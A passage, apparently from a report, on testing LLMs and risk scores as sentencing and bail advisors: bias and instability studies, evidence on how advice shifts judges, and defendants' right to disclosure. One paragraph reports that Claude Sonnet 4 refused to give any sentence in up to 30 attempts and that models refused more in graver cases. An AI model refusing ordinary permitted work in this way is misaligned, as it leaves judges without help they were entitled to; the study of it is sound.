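A court has to repeat these checks whenever the supplier changes the questions, the weights or the cut-offs. It also has to repeat them now and then even if the software stays the same, because policing and the mix of defendants change.

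### Testing an LLM's forecasts and sentences

If a court uses an LLM to predict reoffending, the same tests apply. The early results aren't encouraging. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) includes a case study in which gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, estimated which of two defendants was more likely to reoffend. Its answers added nothing to what the ordinary recorded facts already explained. In a pilot study, *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment*, LLMs and professionals assessed offenders with HCR-20, a structured guide to the risk of violence. The models put 47% of their assessments in the top risk bands, and the professionals put 30% there. This difference alone can't show who was right, but a court that replaced the professionals with the models would rate many more defendants as high risk.

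A proposed sentence is harder to test. Testers can compare it with the sentence a judge imposed, but this again counts agreement with judges' mistakes as success. They can also check for properties that sound advice needs whatever the right sentence is. The same file should produce the same advice, legally irrelevant facts shouldn't change it, and the law that the LLM cites should exist. A system that recommended five years for every burglar could pass all these checks, so they can't show that a sentence is right. But a system that fails them is hard to defend under any theory of punishment.

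Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, did both kinds of test on a large scale. They took 1,100 Chinese judgments and changed one fact at a time, using 65 facts such as the defendant's sex, the judge's age and whether the court broadcast the trial online. They left out crimes for which a fact is legally relevant, such as occupation in a bribery case. This produced 177,100 sets of case facts, for which they asked 16 LLMs for sentences. In the main analysis, they set the models' "temperature", which controls the randomness of answers, to zero. Even so, a change that should have made no difference altered the result in more than 15% of cases on average.

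Changes to a sentence may go up in one case and down in the next, so they don't necessarily show bias. Hu and colleagues therefore looked for consistent shifts in one direction. They made 96 comparisons for each model. At the loosest threshold they used, about ten of these would look significant by chance. Fourteen of the 15 models had more significant results than chance would plausibly explain. The shifts often resembled those that researchers have found in human courts, with lighter sentences for women and heavier ones for people with rural household registration.

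The models also did poorly at matching real sentences, missing the actual prison term by an average of about 65 months, or 219% of its length. A sentence that is too short can't be off by more than 100%, so some of the proposed sentences must have been far too long. The models that came closer to the real sentences tended to show more bias, which makes sense if they had partly learned to predict the judges' own bias. Newer models in the sample were no fairer than older ones, but most of the models tested were small or medium-sized and did no extended reasoning before answering, so this result may not apply to the strongest systems.

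### Repeating the question

To interpret a change in the recommended sentence, a tester needs to know how much the recommendation varies when the input stays the same. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, measured this kind of variation in a model that grades other models' answers. GPT-4.1 compared pairs of answers to 500 questions, and Yorke then ran the identical test again at temperature zero. The overall score moved by about one point, but the outcome changed on 21.2% of the questions. Grading answers is different from sentencing, but a court testing an LLM could easily see a steady average even if the recommendation for Reed went from 10 months on Monday to 14 on Tuesday.

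Rewording a request tests something different from repeating it. According to *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026), an AI grader can become more stable across repeated runs while becoming less stable across wordings, or the other way round. Even perfectly stable advice could be biased. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which covers 21 models used as graders, reports that models with highly repeatable answers were often severely biased towards an answer because of its position. Similarly, a sentencing model that reliably added two months because a defendant was unemployed would do very well on a repetition test.

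### Facts that shouldn't matter

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, got much better results than Hu and colleagues. They tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on short cases from ten fields, varying the names, credentials or phrasing. In criminal justice, the decisions almost never flipped. Swapping credentials changed 2.8% of them, below the roughly 5% seen after trivial edits to punctuation or single words.

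Part of the disagreement probably comes from what each study could detect. Basu and Chakraborty gave the models fixed options to choose from, and a model can move from 12 months to 14 without changing the option it picks. Each model was also tested on only about ten criminal cases for each type of change. When Basu and Chakraborty built cases from real COMPAS records, GPT-5.2 changed its answer more often than the models had on the invented cases.

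The study also tested a repair in which the LLM only extracts the facts and a fixed set of rules makes the decision. The repair reduced flips by a median of 49%, but GPT-5.2's flip rate rose from 3.7% to 6.2%. For sentencing, the repair also brings back the problem of fixed fields.

In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026) asked five models (ChatGPT 5 in its Instant and Thinking versions, DeepSeek V3.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) to set a prison term for someone who had embezzled from patients. The defendant was described as either a doctor or a receptionist. Liu aimed for ten usable answers from each model for each description and averaged them. In an earlier experiment, people had given the higher-status defendant about eight months more. DeepSeek gave the doctor about a year more than the receptionist, 3.14 years against 2.08. The other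 models that answered gave the doctor between about three months less and two months more.

Liu also tested whether the models, like human subjects, rate a person's character more highly merely because someone has wronged that person. In one story, a classmate borrows a student's iPad and either returns it or breaks it. Human ratings of the student's character were 0.5 points higher on a nine-point scale when the classmate broke the iPad, and the models' ratings were 0.5 to 1.9 points higher. A sentencing advisor with this tendency might overstate the harm whenever a file describes the victim vividly. People sometimes think less of an assault victim who had first consented to intimacy. None of the models rated such a victim lower, but some had already given the woman in the no-assault version the maximum of nine points, which left no room for a difference to show.

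These results come from one story per bias and ten answers per version, so they are best taken as warnings about which biases to look for. The variation among a single model's answers may matter more than the averages. In a civil discrimination case, Gemini's proposed damages ranged from $20 million to $325 million.

The order of the evidence can matter as well. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) gave simplified criminal cases to two OpenAI models and varied whether the incriminating or the exonerating evidence came first. GPT-4o's judgments of guilt clearly depended on the order. GPT-5.2's depended on it less, and instructions designed to remove the effect didn't reliably work. Testers should look for such effects by changing the case file and comparing the outputs, because asking the model for its reasons may not reveal them. The legal scholar Eric Posner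 says in a lecture covered by the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* that an LLM produces plausible legal arguments, but it's unclear whether those arguments drove its decision.

### Sympathy as a bias or a duty

All these tests assume that the tester knows which facts are irrelevant. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, show why that assumption can be a problem. They gave GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had already run on 31 US federal judges. It was a simulated appeal in a war crimes prosecution, with four versions that varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether precedent supported or opposed the lower court's decision. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy didn't. The judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students behaved like the model.

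Mousicos (2025) reports in *Study*, a trade-press account, that GPT-4o followed precedent in over 90% of cases and the students in 85%. Posner and Saran also tried to make the model act more like a judge, for example by asking it to predict how a panel would rule or telling it outright to consider sympathy. They report in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) that the model acknowledged the sympathetic facts and then dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

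That seems like a virtue on an appeal about a point of law, though Posner and Saran doubt it because they would rather have experienced judges than students. The doubt is much stronger at sentencing, because the law tells the judge to consider the defendant's history and character. A model that dismissed Reed's addiction as a bid for sympathy would make a legal error, and a test that rewarded it for ignoring such facts would measure the wrong thing.

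Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared about 50,000 decisions by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and human participants, including judges, and found similar rigidity in the models. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the rules when told to do justice, while the people balanced the two. The models' decisions also varied much less than the humans' did. This doesn't contradict Hu and colleagues, because a model that changes its answer in 15% of files may still vary less than a group of judges.

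### Invented law and refusals

Whether a cited case exists is one of the few questions about an LLM's advice with a definite answer. Posner noted in the same lecture that courts increasingly receive filings with fabricated citations. He also described an experiment in which AI models made no mistakes in deciding which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute, while human judges made some. A good result on one legal problem therefore doesn't excuse a court from checking the citations. The court could have the LLM draft reasons for a few hundred old cases, then look up every authority cited and count the invented ones separately from real ones that don't support the point.

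Average sentences can hide refusals. In Liu's embezzlement case, Claude Sonnet 4 gave no usable sentence in up to 30 attempts, and the published averages cover only the models that answered. Models also refused more often when the story described an assault with no earlier consent than when it described one with some earlier consent. If an advisor refuses mainly in the gravest cases, the judge is left without help where she may have come to depend on it. A court should want to know the refusal rate for each type of offence.

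### Newer models

*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) is the most recent large test in a criminal setting. It covers 20 models, some as recent as GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The models played jurors with assigned backgrounds in 500 invented cases and returned 432,000 verdicts, some after reading a statement from the defendant and some without one. On a severity scale from 0 to 15, the statement made Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts 0.55 points milder on average and Claude Opus 4.6's 0.39 points harsher. It hardly affected Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The shifts are small and concern verdicts on guilt, not sentences, but if a court changed models, a statement that would have helped a defendant could hurt him instead.

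There seems to be no published sentencing test of even newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. Their better general performance doesn't show how they would sentence, and researchers can hardly keep pace with new releases. A court that wants to use one would have to test it on local cases and fix the model version, prompt and settings in its contract. If the supplier can replace the model, the judge may be reading advice from a system that nobody has tested.

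## How advice changes the sentences judges pass

Once a court has tested and adopted an advisor, judges still have to decide what to do with its advice. The best evidence on how they do this comes from American courts that adopted risk scores and recommendations years ago, because researchers can compare judges' decisions with and without them. Of the four main studies, only the one from Virginia concerns sentencing. The others, from Kentucky, Wisconsin and a mid-Atlantic city, concern bail, which sets the conditions for a defendant's release from jail before trial. A bail decision is mostly a prediction, often made within minutes, so the bail studies tell us more about how judges react to advice than about how much it would change a sentence. None of the four studies involved advice from an LLM.

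### Sentencing in Virginia

In the early 2000s, Virginia built a risk score into its sentencing guidelines for nonviolent felonies such as theft, fraud and drug offences. The state wanted to give a large share of low-risk offenders a punishment other than jail or prison, known as diversion. If an offender scored below a cut-off, the guidelines recommended diversion, but the judge could refuse.

The cut-off allows a comparison called regression discontinuity. Two offenders one point apart carry almost the same risk, but if the cut-off falls between them, only one comes to court with a recommendation of diversion. A sudden jump in sentences at that point is therefore probably due to the recommendation. In a 2019 draft, Stevenson and Doleac reported that offenders just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison and received sentences about 23% shorter. In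 the *Online Appendix* (2023) to the finished article, they put the difference at 1.75 months, against an average sentence of 10.7 months. The margin of error runs from about 0.2 to 3.3 months, so the recommendation very probably shortened sentences, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

Judges still refused diversion more often than they granted it. *Risk Assessment as Policy*, a study of immigration detention that compares override rates across settings, reports that Virginia's judges overrode 57% of recommendations for diversion and 27% of recommendations against it. Garrett and Monahan's *Judging Risk* describes use of the tool as highly variable from judge to judge, and their survey found judges divided over whether risk assessment belongs in sentencing.

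Stevenson and Doleac estimated the score's overall effect by comparing offenders who qualified for it with offenders who didn't, before and after Virginia introduced it. Before the change, about 79% of the qualifying group went to jail or prison. They estimated that the score raised this share by one percentage point, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. Judges apparently became more lenient toward people with low scores and harsher toward people with high ones, which left the overall rate about the same.

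If the score had helped judges identify the more dangerous offenders, this exchange should have reduced crime. Before the change, about 19% of qualifying offenders had a new felony conviction within three years. Afterwards, the estimated rate was 0.8 percentage points higher, and the margin of error allows for a fall of at most about 0.2 points.

One reason is that the tool's forecasts were weak, with an AUC of 0.58. Another is that judges were lenient to young offenders, giving them sentences about 24% shorter than those of older offenders with the same risk score and guideline sentence. In the 2019 draft, Stevenson and Doleac estimated that the score still raised the chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 points. A retributive judge had good reason to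 resist the recommendations, though anyone who measures only crime prevention will call this a misuse of the tool.

Statewide, the 2019 draft found no sign that the score widened the sentencing gap between black and white defendants, although the estimates couldn't rule out a moderate increase. But the gap widened in the courts that responded most to the score, partly because black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges sentenced them more harshly than white defendants with the same score. In the appendix, with risk score and guideline sentence held equal, black defendants' sentences were about 15% longer. Some of that difference may reflect facts about the cases that judges knew but the data left out, so it isn't necessarily all bias. Still, a court that checks only whether the scores are fair will miss disparities that arise when judges choose which defendants' scores to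 disregard.

The study's emphasis changed between the draft and publication. In the 2019 abstract, Stevenson and Doleac wrote that judges seemed to use the scores less over time. They left this out of the 2024 abstract, perhaps because the finding weakened or perhaps only to save space. They stressed instead that strict adherence to the recommendations would have meant less incarceration but longer sentences for young people. The effect on incarceration depends on what would have replaced the judges' sentences. In the appendix's four simulations, the incarceration rate falls by 19 points if every low-risk offender avoids custody, falls by 7 points in two other versions, and rises by about 5 points in the fourth.

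### Bail in Kentucky

Virginia's judges received the low-risk label and the diversion recommendation together, so a jump at the cut-off can't show which mattered. Kentucky's bail reform of June 2011 comes closer to separating the two because it added a recommendation to risk levels that judges already had.

The Kentucky tool was a checklist of twelve questions, reproduced in *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), an article published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. A pending case added 7 points, for example, and a prior felony conviction added 1. Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. A court officer described the case to the judge by telephone and could give the risk level, but never the points. The new law required the officer to give the level. A judge who set money bail against the recommendation had to give a reason, but "flight risk" was enough.

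Albright studied about 131,000 cases from 2011 to 2013. In low- and moderate-risk cases, release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points from a base of 31%, an increase of about 50%. High-risk cases, for which the law recommended nothing, showed no similar rise. This increase overstates the effect of the recommendation, since judges who had never asked about the risk level now heard it in every case.

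Albright therefore looked at defendants on either side of the line between 13 and 14 points:

1. After the reform, defendants just under the line were 12.7 points more likely to get release without money bail than defendants just over it. But they also had a different label ("moderate" instead of "high") and fewer of them had felony convictions.
2. Before the reform, the labels and the convictions differed in the same way, and nobody had a recommendation. The gap was 6.5 points.
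3. Subtracting one gap from the other leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation.
4. Some of those 6.2 points could still come from judges who hadn't used the labels before. At the line between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation was the same on both sides, the label made a difference of 7.9 points before the reform and 9.9 after it. The ratio suggests that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases.
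5. Correcting for the other 20% puts the effect of the recommendation between 4.6 and 6.2 points.

Without a recommendation, only 16% of defendants at the line were released without money bail, so this is a relative increase of 30 to 40%. A separate check looked at defendants who faced only a misdemeanor charge and had no risk factors. The judge could have learned almost nothing from hearing "low risk" in these cases, but the rate of release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

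The design is careful, but the data from before the reform cover less than three months, so the estimate of the earlier gap at the line is imprecise. The recommendation also came from a statute, and judges may give more weight to the legislature's advice than to the same advice in a software company's report.

### Less blame as an explanation

If Kentucky's judges learned nothing new about the defendants, they may have changed their decisions because, as Albright suggests, a mistake has milder consequences for a judge when it matches the advice. Judges have lenient mistakes to fear, because everybody can see who released a defendant who goes on to commit a crime, while nobody can tell whether a jailed defendant would have behaved well outside.

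In Albright's model, the judge sets money bail if

$$\frac{c_d}{c_m} < \frac{p_m}{p_d}$$

Here $p_m$ is the chance that the defendant will misbehave if released without money bail, and $p_d$ is the chance that money bail will keep him in jail. For the judge, $c_d$ is how bad it is to have a defendant jailed, and $c_m$ is how bad it is to make a visible mistake. Suppose $p_m$ is 0.3 and $p_d$ is 0.6, which makes the right side 0.5. If a visible mistake is 2.5 times as bad for her as a jailed defendant, the left side is 0.4 and she sets money bail. If the legislature's recommendation reduces the blame on her, so that a mistake is only 1.8 times as bad, the left side rises to about 0.56 and she releases him without money bail, even though her forecast is the same.

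The Kentucky results fit this model and don't fit the idea that recommendations only convey forecasts, but other explanations are possible. Judges may have complied because they respect the legislature, because agreeing was a little quicker than giving a reason, or because they took the new law as a sign that they had been too strict. Each of these would make lenient decisions more common in low- and moderate-risk cases without changing decisions in high-risk cases. In another version of the abstract, Albright writes more broadly of "changing the cost of certain decisions", which would cover several of these explanations.

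Court records don't measure blame, so the direct support for this reading is anecdotal. Judges in New York City told courtrooms that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. After a man released on low bail killed someone, a Milwaukee prosecutor faced calls for removal, partly because the bail didn't match the risk assessment. A better test would compare judges shortly before an election with judges who have just won one. If blame is the explanation, the recommendation should matter more to those about to face election.

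A second Virginia tool, for sex offenders, gives the blame hypothesis some support from sentencing. A high score raised the top of the recommended range by up to 300%, and no score lowered it. *The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessment at Sentencing*, by Stevenson and Doleac, reports that sentences for sexual assault rose sharply, as one would expect, but sentences for rape fell. In the 2019 draft of their main study, they had proposed that a low score might shield judges politically, which they called the "Willie Horton hypothesis" after an offender who featured in attack adverts in the 1980s. Many of the judges they interviewed said that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than holding someone who wouldn't have. Such a shield could explain the shorter sentences for rape, but it less easily explains why judges didn't use it in sexual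 assault cases.

### A randomised trial of bail advice

The Virginia and Kentucky studies rely on comparing groups that a law or a cut-off happened to create. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers created the groups themselves by giving a judge the Public Safety Assessment in a randomly chosen half of cases and withholding it in the rest. The judge chose between cash bail and release on a signature, and the assessment included a recommendation of one or the other.

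*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases from the trial. When the judge didn't see the recommendation, the decision agreed with it a little under 70% of the time. Seeing it raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points. When the decision and the recommendation differed, the recommendation was usually harsher.

The extra agreement didn't make the decisions better. An error here means either releasing someone who goes on to commit a new crime or setting cash bail for someone who wouldn't have committed one. Errors of the cash bail kind are invisible in any single case, but random assignment gets round the problem. Since the two groups of defendants are alike, they contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble. If the judge correctly releases fewer of those people in one group, she must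 be setting unnecessary cash bail for more of them. In symbols, with $FP$ for the share of unnecessary cash bail, $TN$ for the share of correct releases, and subscripts 1 and 0 for cases with and without the advice,

$$FP_1 - FP_0 = TN_0 - TN_1$$

On this measure, neither kind of error changed significantly, nor did the total. The estimates were fairly precise, so a large benefit is unlikely.

These are interim results from about 40% of the cases in the trial, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them to illustrate their method. The same judge decided cases both with and without the tool. A judge who has seen a few hundred recommendations may start to guess the hidden ones, which would make the measured effect too small.

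### Why frequent overrides don't show independence

Judges overrode the advice often in all three places, and in all three the advice changed what they did.

| Place and decision | Overrides when judges had the advice | Estimated effect of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia, sentencing | 57% of recommendations for diversion | 6 points less custody at the cut-off (2019 draft) |
| Kentucky, bail | about 54% of recommendations for release without money bail | up to 15 points more such releases |
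| Dane County, bail | about 25% of all recommendations | 5.6 points more agreement |

(The last two override rates are arithmetic from the published figures. In Kentucky, 31% plus 15 points leaves 54% of cases in which judges still set money bail.)

Court statistics on how often judges follow or override advice don't measure how much the advice changes their sentences. Suppose the advice for Reed is 14 months. A judge who would have given him 8 months sees the advice and gives him 11. The court will record this as an override, although the advice added three months to his sentence. Another judge, like Taylor's Judge Judy, had reached 14 months on her own. She will be recorded as following the advice, even though it had no effect on her decision.

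What matters for independence is the difference the advice makes. If $D$ is the judge's decision and $R$ the recommendation, the influence on agreement is

$$I = P(D = R \mid \text{shown}) - P(D = R \mid \text{hidden})$$

An override rate gives only the term for cases where the judge saw the advice. Kentucky's judges agreed with the advice in about 46% of cases. If they would have made the same decisions without it, $I$ is zero. If they would never have released anyone without money bail, $I$ is 46 percentage points. The override rate is 54% either way. Earlier data from Kentucky and the Dane County cases where the advice was hidden make it possible to distinguish between such possibilities. A court that gives every judge the advice in every case from the first day will never have such data.

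Even $I$ misses part of the influence when the decision is a number of months. The judge who moved from 8 to 11 months didn't match the recommendation before or after seeing it, so $I$ doesn't count her change. To measure the influence on sentence lengths, a court has to compare the average sentence with and without the advice, and preferably the whole distribution.

Judges in Virginia often depart from the tool's recommendations. Such departures are usually cited as reassurance, but they don't show how the advice changes the sentences judges pass, only that judges don't accept every recommendation.

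### Whether overrides improve bail decisions

A judge who overrides the tool may have caught something it missed, or may be making a mistake. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) provides the most direct evidence. It found that in a large mid-Atlantic city, 90% of bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better.

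Their method accounts for differences in leniency. If a judge releases 70% of defendants, they compare her results with those the algorithm would have had by releasing the 70% with the lowest scores. A judge who releases more people than the algorithm recommends therefore does worse in the comparison only if she releases the wrong ones. Nobody knows how the defendants she jailed would have behaved, so the researchers estimate it from defendants released by more lenient judges, who received similar cases more or less at random.

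According to the 2023 working paper by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, the judges' discretion raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of judges' overrides were no better than random. Good and bad judges overrode the tool about equally often and for similar-looking defendants, so the override rate is no better a measure of skill than of independence.

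The better judges seem to differ from the weaker ones in how they use facts the algorithm doesn't have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, and the weaker ones to demographic factors such as race. After hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, the weaker judges also became more likely to jail plainly low-risk defendants. Angelova and colleagues treat this as an overreaction to a vivid event. Albright notes that fear of blame could also explain it, since a shocking case makes leniency look riskier for the judge as well as for the public.

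All this appears to contradict Dane County, where the tool alone would have produced more false positives than the judge. It may not. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the tool's actual recommendations, which called for cash bail more often than the judge did. Angelova and colleagues tested how well an algorithm ranks people once it releases the same number as the judge. A tool can be good at ranking defendants and still have its cut-off in the wrong place. (They are also different tools in different cities, and the Dane County evidence concerns far fewer decisions.)

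This result applies only partly to sentencing. Bail law in that city forbids judges to consider anything except the risk of misconduct, so a release that ends in a new arrest can fairly be called an error. A sentencing judge who gives Reed a community order despite a high score may have other aims, so a new burglary wouldn't by itself make the sentence wrong. But if she says she overrode the score because she could see that Reed wouldn't reoffend, the finding gives reason to doubt her, since most bail judges who thought they could see such things were mistaken.

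### Anchoring and automation bias

Blame and disagreement about aims are reasons a judge might react to advice, but some of the effect may be less deliberate. In anchoring, a number someone has already seen pulls their later numerical judgment towards it, even if the number is worthless. In a German experiment by Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack, legal professionals rolled loaded dice to produce a prosecutor's demand in an invented shoplifting case. Those who rolled the higher total gave longer sentences.

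Experiments with invented cases can exaggerate the effect of advice, because nobody goes to prison and the judge has little else to go on. A study of real sentences by Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl, which Albright describes, is better evidence here. It used cases in which someone had made an arithmetic error in calculating the guideline sentence. Recommendations that were too high raised the sentences judges imposed, and those that were too low reduced them. The judges had the facts of each case and could in principle have redone the calculation.

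This result is also relevant to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. People, not machines, calculated the guideline sentences, but a judge who doesn't check a colleague's worksheet seems unlikely to check software whose weights are secret.

However, the override rates show that judges don't accept all the advice they receive. Dasha Pruss's *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) examines the opposite problem, in courts where judges resist a risk tool. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of that research criticises the common assumption that people rely uncritically on such tools. Judges differ widely in how closely they follow recommendations, and they treat different types of defendants inconsistently.

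Decision-makers may respond differently to an algorithm depending on the defendant's age or social and economic status. Albright cites two sources for this point: the Virginia study and work by Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan on judges and relatively poor defendants. So a judge may readily accept a high score for one defendant but look for reasons to doubt the same score for another. Telling judges to rely less on the advice wouldn't fix that inconsistency.

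Officials sometimes follow a risk tool almost without exception, but the reason may have little to do with psychology. *Risk Assessment as Policy* reports that US immigration officers almost never overrode a tool's recommendation to detain someone, and suggests that this is because the officers lack independence. A judge with secure tenure is more independent than an officer whose superiors wrote the tool, and a judge facing reappointment is somewhere in between.

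### When and how to show the advice

Telling judges to be careful won't remove these effects, but a court controls what judges see on the page and when they see it. The evidence is uneven.

There is good evidence from bail decisions in Kentucky that recommending an action affects judges' decisions beyond the effect of the risk level alone. A court that wants to inform its judges without steering them should leave the recommendation out. A court or legislature that wants to steer judges, perhaps because they jail too many low-risk people, has a reason to include it, but should admit that it is making policy.

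Risk categories also influence judges. In Kentucky after the reform, moving from 5 points to 6 changed a defendant's label from "low" to "moderate" and cut the chance of release without money bail by 9.9 percentage points, although the two scores mean nearly the same risk. Judges heard the label but not the score. Giving them the score and its associated reoffending rate might reduce such jumps, but Albright's data can't show whether it would, and judges may anchor on a precise number too.

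Advice can give the judge a single figure or a range. A judge given a range of 10 to 18 months can at least see that 14 isn't the only reasonable answer, but a range may still do harm. In Virginia's sex offender cases, the tool changed only the top of the range, and the 2019 draft found that sentences were 34% longer for offenders just above the relevant cut-off than for those just below it. This is evidence that the endpoints matter, but because both groups had ranges, it doesn't show whether a single figure would have done better or worse. Switching to ranges would also make judges look more compliant even if their sentences stayed the same, because a sentence of 11 months overrides advice of 14 but falls inside the range.

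**Before or after a provisional view.** None of the four main studies varied when judges saw the advice, so the case for having the judge settle on a provisional sentence first is mainly an inference from anchoring. If she has already settled on 8 months for Reed, the figure of 14 can't shape her first reading of the file. Her provisional sentence also lets the court see that she later moved to 11. The drawback is that people defend positions they have taken, so a judge who has written down 8 months may ignore advice that gives her a good reason to change it.

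It is also hard to make sure that judges choose a provisional sentence before they see the advice. If the score is in the pre-sentence report, or the prosecutor mentions it in her argument, the judge sees it before she has formed a view. A court would have to withhold that page and ask the lawyers not to mention the score until the judge has chosen a provisional sentence. It could then randomly assign cases so that judges see the advice first in some and choose a provisional sentence first in others, and compare how far the final sentences are from the recommendation. The court could also test whether judges catch errors by repeating the exercise in training, with plainly wrong advice in some cases. These cases should be invented, because nobody should plant a wrong recommendation in a real case.

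Courts need not give judges advice in every case. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated that showing the recommendation in Dane County would have reduced errors only for defendants who had relatively high scores for new crime and missed court dates and were also flagged for violence. Even limiting it to those cases would have cut the error rate by just one percentage point. In the mid-Atlantic city, where a tenth of the judges did better than the algorithm and most did worse, the best arrangement would depend on the judge, but a chief justice seems unlikely to announce which judges must follow the algorithm.

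LLM advice can include an argument, which none of these formats did. Kentucky's judges heard a checklist's one-word result over the telephone, and it changed decisions. A page of reasons written for Reed's case might help the judge notice a fact she had missed, or it might make her feel that she has already weighed the case. In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues ran Llama 3, an open LLM, on the same information as the risk tool, and its decisions were harsher than the judge's. But they tested the model deciding alone, so the result can't show how a judge would have reacted to its advice. To separate the effect of the argument from that of the number, a court could show some judges only the number, others only the reasons, and others both.

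## Disclosing the advice and letting the defendant challenge it

If a judge has read an AI's reasons for sending Reed to prison, Reed's lawyer can answer them only if he has read them too. Each side has a motive to point out errors in the file that hurt it, so courts don't expect the judge to find every error herself, but neither side can point out errors in advice that only the judge sees.

### What the defence needs

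To contest AI advice, a defendant needs to know that the court used it. The defendant also needs the inputs, the output, either the method or some way to test it, and enough time to prepare a challenge. In practice, these requirements mean different things for a risk score and an LLM.

| | Risk score | LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The tool, its version and what the court used it for | The same, plus who put the question and when |
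| Inputs | Every recorded answer and where it came from | The whole prompt, any standing instructions and every document supplied |
| Output | The total, the decile, the label and the norm group | Every answer in full, including the ones nobody used |
| Method or test | Weights and cut-offs, or a recalculation with corrected answers | Model version, settings and access to the same system |
| Time | Enough to check the records | Enough to check the records and rerun the question |

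A notice that AI helped write a report is of little use by itself. ABC15's *Court releases DUI suspect after AI-generated police report* describes an Arizona arrest in October 2026. The trooper's report ended with a statement that an AI product had helped to generate it and that all the facts came from the officer's own account. The court commissioner, Daniel Fenzel, didn't have that account and didn't know how much of the report the AI had written. He decided that he couldn't weigh the report, and released the driver. ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* covers a later case, in which he found probable cause for some of the charges but gave the evidence limited weight for the same reason. Neither hearing was a sentencing, but a judge would have the same problem with a pre-sentence report that disclosed only that AI had helped to prepare it.

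With a risk score, the defence can check the inputs against the criminal record. But finding a mistake doesn't show whether it mattered. The COMPAS violence score is a weighted sum, so correcting one quantity changes the total by

$$\Delta S = w_3 \times \Delta\,\text{violence}$$

Suppose Reed's total is −1.1, just inside the high band, and the officer has overstated his history of violence by one unit. If the weight on that item, $w_3$, is 0.05, the corrected total is −1.15 and he stays in the high band. If it is 0.2, the total falls to −1.3 and the label changes to medium. Reed's lawyer can't tell whether the error changed the label, because the published guide doesn't give the weight. If someone reran the tool with the right answer, the lawyer could find out without learning the weight.

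When the advice comes from an LLM, the defence needs the prompt as much as the answer, because a page arguing for custody won't show whether the clerk asked for an argument for custody. The defence also needs the list of documents the model was given, since the model can't mention a clinic's letter that nobody uploaded. It needs the discarded answers too, because if the clerk asked three times, got 10, 12 and 14 months, and gave the judge only the 14, that figure would look much more certain than it was.

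With access to the same version of the model, the defence can add the clinic's letter and ask again. Without that access, an outside expert may be unable to check the output. Criminal Legal News' *When AI Invents the Pixels* reports a similar objection to AI-enhanced video at a trial, where a forensic expert testified that independent examiners couldn't readily reproduce the results. The supplier may also retire a model before an appeal, so a court should at least save every input and output.

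US federal law gives defendants ten days to review the pre-sentence report. That seems a reasonable minimum for AI advice too, which is harder to check.

### Secret information in *Gardner v. Florida*

*Gardner v. Florida* (1977), a death penalty case, strongly influenced American law on undisclosed sentencing information. The U.S. Supreme Court reviewed the sentence of a man who had killed his wife. The jury had advised life imprisonment, but the judge read a pre-sentence report and sentenced him to death. The defence lawyer never saw the confidential part of the report. That part was also missing from the file sent to the Florida Supreme Court, which still upheld the sentence.

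The U.S. Supreme Court vacated Gardner's sentence. Justice Stevens, writing for three justices, held that Gardner had been denied due process because the sentence rested partly on information "which he had no opportunity to deny or explain". A fourth justice, Brennan, agreed on this point.

Florida had offered four reasons for secrecy. The first was that people speak more freely about a defendant in confidence. Stevens replied that they also pass on gossip more freely, and that a promise of secrecy may prevent anyone from checking it. Florida also feared delay, but a judge can avoid that by disregarding the disputed material, and if the material is too important to disregard, the time is well spent. Florida's third reason was that psychiatric details might upset a prisoner's rehabilitation. That could hardly justify hiding them from his lawyer, and it was irrelevant once the judge had decided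 on a death sentence. Finally, Florida said that judges could be trusted to use secret information responsibly. Stevens answered that this treats the defence lawyer as unnecessary, even though courts often get at the truth through argument between the two sides.

That last exchange is the most relevant to AI advice. A judge may believe she knows how much weight a score deserves and be wrong in a way that Reed's lawyer would have spotted.

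Under *Gardner*, the full report must also go into the record for the appeal court, even if the judge has good cause to withhold part of it. Gardner kept his claim even though his lawyer had not asked for the confidential pages.

### *State v. Loomis*

In Gardner's case the defence never saw the information. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the defendant saw his risk score but not how it was calculated, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court had to decide whether that was enough.

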